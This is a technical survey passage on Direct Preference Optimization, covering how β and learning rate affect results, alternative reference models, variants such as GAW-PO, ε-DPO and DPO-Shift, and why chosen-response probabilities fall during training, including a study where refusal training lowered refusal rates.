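In the paper's toy problem, a small recurrent network shifted probability to unseen sequences at all three values of β tested (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5). The distribution of that probability varied from run to run.

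### Grids of learning rate and β

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate and β. They used AdamW to train five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for one epoch on about 259,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset built for the OLMo 3 models. They trained each model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), plus some further settings. They evaluated the models on four chat benchmarks, where another model judged the responses, and seven benchmarks with fixed answers or rules.

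At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on the Elo scale, a rating system based on pairwise wins. With that gap, the better model should win 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, but the worst settings lowered the model's rating.

Validation loss did not reliably identify the best settings. On a scale from 0 (best setting) to 1 (worst), the setting with the lowest loss averaged 0.53 across all benchmarks. For the smallest model, the lowest-loss setting was the worst of all for chat. This could be partly because DPO losses at different values of β are not comparable, so Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the learning rates separately within each β. The correlation between low loss and good performance still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size.

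They also checked how often the implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in the training pairs, which rescaling by β doesn't affect. This measure ranked the learning rates almost perfectly in the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but the correlations in the larger models were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly found with Pythia that, within any one model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward showed a clear relationship with win rates.

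The best β depended on the dataset. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same fine-tuned models. The table shows the settings with the best average over all eleven benchmarks. The last column shows how the best Dolci setting performed on UltraFeedback, again on a scale from 0 (the best of the nine) to 1 (the worst).

| Model size | Best on Dolci: learning rate, β | Best on UltraFeedback: learning rate, β | Dolci choice used on UltraFeedback |
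|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |

On Dolci, the lowest β in the grid (0.01) performed best at every size, and on UltraFeedback the highest (0.04) performed best at every size but one. The optimum could therefore lie outside the grid, lower on Dolci and higher on UltraFeedback.

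Some of the difference between datasets may come from run length. One epoch takes about 2,031 steps on Dolci and 469 on UltraFeedback. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is about 0.002 on both datasets, so the higher learning rate on UltraFeedback may make up for fewer steps. The match could be a coincidence, because the best learning rate on UltraFeedback is at the edge of the grid. Run length also would not explain why a higher β did better.

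The choice of benchmark affected the best learning rate more than the best β. For the 8-billion-parameter model on Dolci, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and ten times higher for the fixed-answer benchmarks, but the best β was 0.01 for both. Three Llama models trained on Dolci also did best overall at low β, with 0.01 for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models and 0.02 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

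Settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes. Of the nine shared settings, the one that worked best at 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst at 4 billion. Short runs on the target model were a better guide to the final ranking. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final one, and at 4 billion parameters the best setting at that point was also the best at the end. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be noise.

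### Where a small β breaks the model

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the Llama 2-based Tulu 2, on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability.

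| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate output | 68.0% |

Both models did best at a β well below 0.1, the value in the published recipes that Liu and colleagues followed. Tulu 2 scored highest at β = 0.02, but at 0.01 it was worse than before training, and at 0.005 it no longer produced usable text.

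The ranking results agree with the mathematics of the optimum. Both models initially favoured the rejected response in most pairs, and a large β preserves much of that preference. Lowering β corrected more rankings, but the policies that ranked the most pairs correctly wrote the worst responses of all the trained models. Because Liu and colleagues selected each checkpoint by its validation loss, these scores do not show how quality changed during a run, and runs at different values of β may have stopped at different points.

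At a small β, a minority of tokens changed probability far more than the rest. Among common tokens, the one that marks the end of a response fell most in probability on average, so the models wrote longer answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that a penalty on whole sequences does not prevent extreme changes to individual tokens.

In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) found a more severe breakdown in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They trained it with AdamW on about 209,000 pairs filtered from Dolci, using seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002, and measured its average score on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Ordinary DPO did best near β = 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below it. At β = 0.002 it had lost almost all of its performance, with declines in all four areas.

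The learning rate in this sweep was 1 × 10⁻⁵, five times the rate that Dutulescu and colleagues chose for DPO in their main comparison of methods, so the sweep shows where DPO breaks down at an unusually high learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues used much of the same preference data with lower learning rates, and their Qwen3 models did best at β = 0.01, where the OLMo model was already deteriorating. The models and benchmarks also differ, but the learning rate is a plausible reason for the different results.

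GAW-PO is a variant of DPO that reduces the penalty on some tokens in the rejected response. Before training, it compares the parameter change that would raise each rejected token's probability with the change that would raise the probability of chosen responses. If the two changes are similar, penalising the token would also weaken the chosen behaviour, so GAW-PO gives the token a lower weight. The formula keeps the weights between 0.27 and 0.73, compared with 1 in ordinary DPO.

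Unlike DPO, GAW-PO improved as β fell and did best at β = 0.002. Dutulescu and colleagues also ran two controls at this β. One gave every rejected token the average weight, 0.489, and the other drew random weights between 0 and 1.

| Training at β = 0.002 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weights from gradients | 47.82 |
| Same weight for every token | 45.73 |
| Random weights | 44.46 |
| Model before preference training | 39.86 |

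Even the uniform control, which used random weights, avoided the collapse. It roughly halved the downward push, and this was enough to improve on the starting model by several points at the β where DPO did worst. This fits the analysis by Chen and colleagues, since DPO weights the upward and downward pushes equally at every β. A small β is therefore not harmful in itself. The experiment measured benchmark performance, so it does not show whether the weighted versions also stayed closer to the reference model.

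### Reversals between neighbouring values

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) reported that results changed too abruptly with β to fit a simple rise and fall. The study tested 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three 7-billion-parameter base models (Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5). Pollanen trained small add-ons to each model with AdamW for 200 steps, using four preference pairs per step from data that the paper does not name. The tests compared the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers to 14 short items, three of which tested logic. Pollanen describes a larger β as more "alignment pressure", which is the reverse of the usual reading.

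In the main Mistral run, the average logic score was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, slightly negative at 0.009, and negative at every value outside this range. Pollanen describes this result as a phase transition. Llama 2's logic score stayed negative throughout, even when Pollanen varied the learning rate twentyfold at three values of β. Qwen 1.5 changed smoothly.

The differences inside the band are too small to support that description. Mistral's scores between β = 0.008 and β = 0.012 range from −0.06 to 0.16, while five runs at β = 0.006 that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Other results varied more. On two items that test whether a model resists false claims, the main run at β = 0.01 scored 1.25, but five runs at the same β averaged −0.75. With so few items and such short runs, the study is better evidence that runs should be repeated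 than that a special range of β exists.

Pollanen also tested whether the order of β values matters. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 steps at 0.01 had an average logic score of −0.12. Models trained only at 0.01, for 200 steps, scored 0.29. A paired test over five seeds gave p = 0.032, and a test with weaker assumptions gave p = 0.0625. Pollanen attributes the lower score to the earlier exposure to a higher β, but those models also trained for twice as long. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a run of 400 steps at β = 0.01.

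### Why a small β causes drift only in some runs

The policies with the weakest regularization moved furthest from the reference in the sweep by Rafailov and colleagues, but the policy with the smallest β barely moved in Kruzhilov's sweep with plain SGD. The optimizer explains much of the difference, because SGD's steps shrink in proportion to β, while RMSProp and AdamW largely cancel that factor.

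A small β raises the margin at which the DPO loss flattens out, but this matters only if the run is long enough for the policy to reach that margin. The table gives a simplified calculation for a single pair. In the SGD row, the learning rate times the squared gradient length times the number of steps is 1,000. The other rows represent an optimizer that cancels β. In those rows, the margin Δ grows at a constant rate until βΔ reaches 5 or the run ends, which limits Δ to 10 nats in the short run and 200 in the long one.

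| Final margin in nats | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 4.9 | 22 | 6.9 |
| Rescaled steps, short run | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Rescaled steps, long run | 200 | 50 | 5 |

With SGD, the largest margin occurs at an intermediate β. In the short training run with rescaled steps, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 has no effect, because neither policy moves far enough for the loss to flatten. In the long training run, the same change quadruples the margin. Raising the learning rate has the same effect as training for longer, which would help explain why a low β did so much damage in the OLMo sweep.

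When a study does not measure the KL, it can be unclear even whether a smaller β moved the policy more or less. Pollanen reports a final preference margin for Mistral of 1.4 at β = 0.0005 and 8.3 at β = 0.1, but the paper's definition does not make clear whether these figures include the factor β, as implicit rewards do. If they do, the values of Δ are 2,800 and 83, and the policy moved much more at the smaller β. If they don't, it moved less at the smaller β.

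A sweep of β at a fixed learning rate cannot distinguish between several possible causes of a poor result. If quality drops at β = 0.005, the policy may have moved too far from the reference, taken steps that were too large for that β, or passed its best point early in the run. Training may also have put too much weight on pairs that the policy already ranked correctly. A lower learning rate or earlier stopping might fix some of these problems without changing β.

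To separate the causes, an experiment would need to use several learning rates at each β, measure the KL, and compare runs that reached the same KL. Rafailov and colleagues measured the KL but used one learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues varied the learning rate but judged the runs by loss and benchmark scores. Kruzhilov's matched runs varied both β and the learning rate and measured the KL, but the learning rate always changed in inverse proportion to β, so each β had only one learning rate.

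### Adjusting β during training

If the best β depends on the data, a single value may not suit every pair in a dataset. β-DPO, a method from 2024, adjusts β for each batch using a running estimate of the implicit reward margins. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that this gives every pair in a batch the same β, and that the result depends on how the training software divides the batch. Their method, ε-DPO, chooses β separately for each pair.

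For each pair, ε-DPO considers two nearby values, β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε), where ε is a small number. It needs to know how the policy would behave if training had used them. Training extra models would be too expensive, so the method estimates their logits from those of the current policy, f, and the reference, f_ref:

lower β: (1 + ε)f − εf_ref

higher β: (1 − ε)f + εf_ref

The lower β corresponds to a policy slightly further from the reference, and the higher β to one slightly closer. If the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one rise steadily from the higher β through the current one to the lower, the method uses the lower β for that pair. If they fall steadily, it uses the higher β. Otherwise, it leaves β unchanged. The test reuses the logits computed for the DPO loss, so it requires no further passes through either model.

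After each step, the average of the values chosen for the batch becomes the new starting β. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, one step can move β only as far as 0.099 or 0.101, but the changes accumulate. If every pair received the lower value for a hundred steps, β would fall to 0.037.

The formulas also show which pairs get a lower β. For small ε, moving away from the reference favours the chosen response when

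Δ > K_w − K_l

where K_w and K_l are the reverse KL divergences at each token position, added up along the chosen and rejected responses. When the two sums are similar, the method lowers β for pairs with a positive margin and raises it for pairs with a negative one. Most margins become positive as training succeeds, so the rule should tend to loosen regularization over time.

Lee and colleagues tested ε-DPO on instruction-tuned models with UltraFeedback, and on Gemma 2 2B with HH-RLHF. They report that it outperformed β-DPO and most other direct methods on chat benchmarks. ε-DPO changes both the average β and how β differs between pairs, so either could explain the improvement. A run that followed the same average β but applied it to every pair would show how much choosing β for each pair contributes.

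### Training against a stronger reference

The DPO loss works with any reference model that can assign probabilities to the responses. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual reference, a copy of the starting model, with two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows each trained model's best score and the β that produced it.

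| Reference | Mistral-7B: best score (β) | Tulu 2: best score (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the starting model | 16.25 (0.01) | 10.46 (0.02) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 (1) | 7.85 (1) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 (0.01) | 11.17 (1) |

A stronger reference helped in two of the four combinations. Tulu 2 trained with the Mistral reference did worse than it had before DPO, and its output was degenerate at β = 0.1 or below. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained. The Mistral models share a base model, whereas Tulu 2 comes from the Llama family. Four combinations are too few to establish that resemblance is necessary, and the researchers did not measure it directly.

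In both successful combinations the best β was 1, at least 50 times higher than with the usual reference. The loss function suggests that this is because, with a different reference, the margin Δ starts at the difference between the two models' log-odds instead of at zero. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response log-odds of 4 over the rejected one, and the policy gives it −1. Δ is then −5, and at β = 1 the loss pushes the policy's log-odds up strongly until they are somewhat above 4. If the policy's log-odds are already 10, Δ is 6 and the loss barely pushes them.

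In this setting, the reference sets a minimum log-odds for each pair, and a large β stops training soon after the policy reaches that minimum. Much of the benefit may therefore come from copying the stronger model's preferences. Mistral-7B's best score was 20.25, almost the same as its reference's 20.55. But copying preferences between given responses does not transfer all of a model's ability, since Tulu 2 remained far below Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 34.40.

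### Moving or removing the reference

TR-DPO, another method from 2024, periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Each replacement resets the margins to zero, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing to training start contributing again.

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how this affects regularization. One round of training to the optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), up to normalisation. If the result becomes the new reference, a second round multiplies the probabilities by the same factor again. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

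π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

If the reward stays fixed and each round reaches its optimum, k rounds that each use the previous round's policy as the reference give the same policy as one round with a coefficient of β/k and the original reference. For example, five rounds at β = 0.5 would give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Real training does not reach the optimum before each reference update, but the penalty still limits only the distance from the latest reference, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing.

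TR-DPO updates the reference model during training, which is meant to reduce overoptimization. Lee and colleagues argue that updates on a fixed schedule can add deviation without improving the model, and report that ε-DPO achieved a better balance between KL and win rate on HH-RLHF.

Other methods use no reference model. Liu and colleagues tested the simplest version, which replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss with the policy's own log-probability. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, or to using a reference that assigns every response equal probability. Mistral-7B scored 12.84 with this loss, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. The best β was 100, at which the loss almost vanishes once the chosen response is slightly more probable than the rejected one. A large β therefore limits how far training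 pushes each pair even without a reference.

SimPO also removes the reference, but it averages the log-probability over the tokens of each response, which reduces the influence of length. It also requires the chosen response to lead the rejected one by a set amount. Dutulescu and colleagues used a lead of 0.3 nats per token and β = 10. They doubled the learning rate in SimPO's official code because the OLMo model did not learn at the original rate. Removing the reference did not ruin the model in this comparison. SimPO averaged 40.63 on their benchmarks, up from 39.86 before training, while DPO at β = 0.1 averaged 41.02.

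Comparisons between DPO and reference-free methods also depend on how well the researchers tuned β. ORPO, which replaces the reference with a likelihood term, scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 in a setup similar to that of Liu and colleagues. That is higher than the 13.42 of Zephyr, a published Mistral model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.25 that Liu and colleagues obtained with DPO at β = 0.01.

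## Experiments that track the probability of preferred responses

Win rates and benchmark scores measure whether a policy improved, but not which responses became less likely. Several groups have therefore tracked the log-probability of the chosen responses during training. It often falls, and researchers disagree about whether this matters. In the most detailed study, *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues began with the smallest possible case, a single prompt with one-token responses.

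### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model has to endorse or reject, and fine-tuned three models to answer them with single words such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never". For each of ten prompts, they then made one word the chosen answer and another the rejected one, and ran 100 steps of DPO at β = 0.1 on that pair alone. They dropped runs in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable optimization could not explain the results.

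The chosen word lost probability at some point in every reported run. The table shows four of the six word pairs. Gains are measured from the start of training and averaged over the runs in which the token was among the three that gained most. In these models, the same word is a different token when it has a space before it or is in lower case.

| Model and preference | Largest fall of the chosen word | Gains after 5 steps | Gains after 100 steps |
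|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" 0.40, "No" 0.27 | "No" after a space 0.44, "no" after a space 0.40 |
| Gemma-2B, "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "No" 0.82 | "No" 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "Yes" 0.53 | "yes" after a space 0.69, "yes" 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Sure" 0.79; in one run each, "Perhaps" 0.34, "Maybe" 0.23, "Never" 0.15, "No" 0.11 | "Sure" 0.86 |

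The falls look more alarming than the overall changes because each is the largest drop between any two steps. "Sure" climbed to 0.98, dropped to 0.39 and finished far above its starting probability. The paper defines displacement by comparing the first policy with the last, so the "Sure" runs show none. "No" and "Never" were each among the words that gained the most probability in one run after five steps, but in no run after 25. After 100 steps, all the sizeable gains in all six pairs belonged to the chosen word or a variant of it.

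The reversals still happened, and one of them appeared in all eight runs. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most after five steps. Ordinary training uses each pair once or a few times, not a hundred times in succession, so it could well end in this early phase.

Chosen words also lost probability in models trained without initial fine-tuning, and in runs with IPO. Displacement therefore doesn't require a large dataset, long responses or initial fine-tuning, which earlier papers had suggested as causes.

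### Why similar pairs lose probability

A language model converts a prompt into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and stores a vector for every token. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. Training widens the gap between the logits of a chosen and a rejected token by shifting the hidden embedding along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Any other token whose vector points in that direction also gets a higher logit.

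Suppose the vectors had only one number, which measured agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels what they have in common and leaves +1, so training shifts the embedding towards agreement. A shift of 0.5 raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers the logits of "No" by 0.5 and "Never" by 1. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Real vectors have many more dimensions, but for all six word pairs Razin and colleagues found that the larger part of the difference between the two tokens' vectors was at right angles to the chosen token's vector.

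Training also adjusts the token vectors, which always pushes the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that this probability could not fall if the hidden embedding stayed fixed. They conclude that the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland derived for fixed features, does not fully explain displacement.

In longer responses, the model computes a hidden embedding at every position. Let H_w be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and H_l the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

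H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

The first term estimates how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's, and the second estimates how much training on the chosen response raises its own probability. A higher score predicts more displacement. If H_w is (1, 0), a rejected response with H_l = (0.2, 0.9) scores −0.8, and a more similar one with H_l = (0.9, 0.4) scores −0.1. If the more similar response were twice as long, its H_l would be about (1.8, 0.8) and its score would rise to about 0.8.

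The theory's exact expression multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions. About 69% of these coefficients were positive in practice, and the CHES score simplifies the expression by setting every coefficient to one. The theory treats hidden embeddings as numbers that training can adjust freely, and it describes only the next small training step.

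The CHES score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained separately on each subset. For all three models, the higher a subset's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, except in the lowest-scoring subset, where it rose. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) nor the similarity of the two responses' final embeddings predicted displacement.

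Length may account for some of this success. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. Almost all of a model's embeddings have positive inner products with one another, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. The comparison did not include length alone as a predictor.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took two models that already declined most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to make them decline more. They took 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and used about 370 of them for training. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both had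 the same label, a reward model chose between them.

After one pass through the data, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals of held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. No label favoured compliance over refusal, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO pushed the probability of one refusal up and the other down. The paper's theory for several prompts, which covers one-token answers, shows that such pairs can interfere with each other, because a token chosen for one prompt loses probability when it is rejected for a related prompt. Stock refusal phrases probably appear in both the chosen and rejected responses of many pairs. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on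 pairs with two non-refusals.

Razin and colleagues compared three ways to prevent the drop in the probability of preferred responses. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The second added a likelihood term to the loss. The third replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs, each made up of a refusal and a non-refusal that people had labelled.

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
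|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO on the 5% with lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose, by more than with the likelihood term |
| DPO with likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not drop |

The filtered runs matter most for interpreting displacement because they show that the size of the drop in probability did not determine the harm. Their chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability, yet the models refused more often. Pairs with low scores tend to contrast a refusal with a non-refusal, so when one wording of a refusal lost probability, other refusals could gain it.

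The filtered runs had less training than the full ones, as well as different data. Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than one batch of 32, so a single pass gave one update instead of about 12. Less training could explain why refusals did not collapse, but not why they increased. The learning rate was also high. Razin and colleagues chose the largest of five rates that still lowered the loss. On the original data this was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the peak rate in the sweep by Rafailov and colleagues. The gold runs used 1 × 10⁻⁶.

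### What a larger β would have done

*Unintentional Unalignment* used β = 0.1 in every DPO run. Its appendices describe tests of other learning rates, which gave similar results in the one-token and CHES experiments. The IPO runs usually used a coefficient of 0.01. In the one-token tests, lower coefficients gave similar results, and higher ones left the log-probabilities nearly unchanged. A higher IPO coefficient sets a smaller target margin, so the runs with higher coefficients probably avoided displacement because the policy hardly moved.

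The mathematics of DPO supports the same conclusion. With a single pair, β can change how fast the preferred response's probability falls, but it can't make it rise instead. If the steps are very small, runs at β = 0.1 and β = 1 pass through the same sequence of policies at different speeds. A large β almost stops training at a smaller margin, which can limit the fall, but it would not have made training on two similar refusals teach the model to refuse. With many pairs, β also changes how much each pair counts, so the sequence of policies would differ. The refusal experiment did not test this effect.

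The probability of chosen responses also depends on how long training runs. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in a preference pair. The chosen responses gained probability at first, but later they and the rejected responses lost probability while the unseen responses gained it. This shift was harmful because the experiment was designed so that the best answer to each prompt was always a chosen response. The effect was mild when chosen and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12, as if sampled from the policy. In that case, the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6.

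Yan and colleagues attribute the late decline to the gradient for the rejected response. If β is below 1, this gradient grows without limit as the response's probability approaches zero, which suggests that a β above 1 would help. But this argument depends on taking derivatives with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the gradients for the two responses are equal in size and shrink as the margin grows, at any β. The toy results are still valid, but they don't show that 1 is a special value.

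### When a fall is harmless

A policy can improve while its chosen responses become less likely. When those responses resemble samples from the reference, any movement away from the reference lowers their average log-probability, by the forward-KL identity from Rafailov and colleagues. In the earlier example with a curt, a plain and a full response, the forward KL at the β = 1 optimum is 0.33, so responses sampled from the reference would lose 0.33 nats of log-probability on average, while the expected reward would rise from 0.70 to 1.35. At β = 10 they would lose about 0.003 nats, but the reward would rise only to 0.76.

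In the same group's summarization sweep, the best policies had already moved some distance from the reference. If the conditions of the forward-KL argument held, the chosen responses should have been less likely under these policies than at the start of training. A developer who stopped training when that probability first fell would then have missed the best policies.

Song and colleagues argue more strongly that a fall in the chosen response's probability can be necessary. Suppose the chosen response has quality 0.5 and probability 0.4, the rejected one has quality 0.4 and probability 0.4, and an unseen response has quality 1 and probability 0.2. Average quality is 0.56. If the unseen response's probability rises to 0.5, while the chosen response's falls to 0.3 and the rejected one's to 0.2, average quality rises to 0.73. In their simulation, DPO shifted probability this way when the responses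 shared features from which the policy could generalise.

Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there. They add that mathematics and reasoning are different because few answers are correct, so nearly all the probability a correct answer loses goes to wrong ones. Several groups have found that DPO lowers scores on benchmarks in these areas.

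Whether a fall in the probability of preferred responses does harm depends on the quality of the responses that become more likely. Neither the loss nor the chosen log-probability measures that quality, so a developer has to sample responses from the trained policy and judge them, as in the refusal experiment. The preference data give some indication of the risk, which is high when few answers are acceptable, or when both responses in a pair share the property that training should strengthen, as when both are refusals. The risk is lower when the chosen responses are mediocre and the model can already write better ones.

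### Changing the balance of the pushes

Most remedies change the equal weight DPO gives to pushing the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The table shows their effect in the earlier example from Chen and colleagues' analysis, where the chosen response's gradient has length 1, the rejected response's has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.6. The values are rates of change in log-probability at the start of training with plain SGD, scaled so that DPO at β = 0.1 lowers the chosen response's log-probability at a rate of 1.

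| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | −1.0 | −14 | +13 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | −2.0 | −28 | +26 |
| DPO-Positive, extra weight 0.5, just after a fall | +1.5 | −11 | +12.5 |
| Likelihood term, weight 0.05 | +4.0 | −8 | +12 |
| DPO-Shift, rejected weight 0.8 | +0.2 | −10 | +10.2 |

Doubling β doubles every rate without changing its sign. With each of the other losses, the probability of the chosen response rises, but the margin grows more slowly. These losses also change when the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fall by the same factor, whereas the DPO loss stays the same.

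Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug*. When the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model, the loss gives extra weight to that response's log-probability. Otherwise, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. The extra weight discourages the chosen response's probability from falling below its reference level. A larger β cannot do this because it limits the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, not the level of either.

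The likelihood term became popular through work on reasoning, notably *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024). Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the term increases the rate of change of the chosen response's log-probability by the term's weight times the squared length of that log-probability's gradient. This contribution is never negative and, unlike that of the DPO loss, does not fade as the margin grows. Here too, β has no equivalent effect, but the term also pulls the policy towards imitating the chosen responses even when better ones exist.

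The best weight varies widely. In February 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported a sweep of five weights from 0.01 to 0.5, using a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B base model and UltraFeedback. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1% but left the raw win rate at 21.9%. The share of pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability barely changed, from 55.9% to 56.3%. They picked the weight on the same benchmark, so even the small improvement may be overstated. They did not report the chosen log-probabilities, so the sweep doesn't show whether a weight of 0.03 stopped displacement.

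At a weight of 0.5, the weighted likelihood loss was about equal to the DPO loss when training began. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted likelihood loss was about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but far too low as a sum over a whole response. At a weight of 0.03, the likelihood term was initially only about 6% as large as the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, the best weights were 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. These weights aren't directly comparable with the others if only one paper averages over tokens. The tasks also differ, since imitating the chosen refusals is the goal of refusal training, whereas in open-ended chat imitation can hold back improvement.

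Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the downward push instead. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − f · β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

The motivation comes from UltraFeedback pairs in which the two responses are almost the same. In one pair, both responses say only "Female." When the texts are identical, DPO's upward push on the preferred response and its downward push on the rejected one cancel exactly, so the pair has no effect. Scaling the downward push by f = 0.8 leaves a fifth of the upward push.

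Yang and colleagues show that, compared with one step of DPO, one step of DPO-Shift changes the chosen log-probability by (1 − f)u₁ and a smoothed measure of how many pairs the policy ranks correctly by (1 − f)u₂. The quantity u₁ is positive when the two responses' gradients point in similar directions, and u₂ is negative unless the chosen gradient is long enough and close enough in direction to the rejected one. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback test set, u₁ was positive in 71.4% of pairs and u₂ was negative in 81.7%. In most cases, a smaller f therefore keeps the chosen response's probability higher but separates the pair less, and they recommend values close to 1. They report that DPO-Shift outperforms DPO on MT-Bench and in their own win-rate comparisons.

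In the example above, the probability of the chosen response stops falling once f drops below 0.83. No value of β has this effect at the start of training. Dutulescu and colleagues' equal-weight control run, which avoided the collapse at β = 0.002, used nearly the same loss as DPO-Shift with f = 0.489.

### Outlier tokens and the total probability of a pair

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a large fall could come from small falls across many tokens or large falls in a few. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on UltraFeedback. Most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in each response had typically fallen by about 10 nats, which divides its probability by about 22,000. A few such outliers cause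 a significant part of the displacement.

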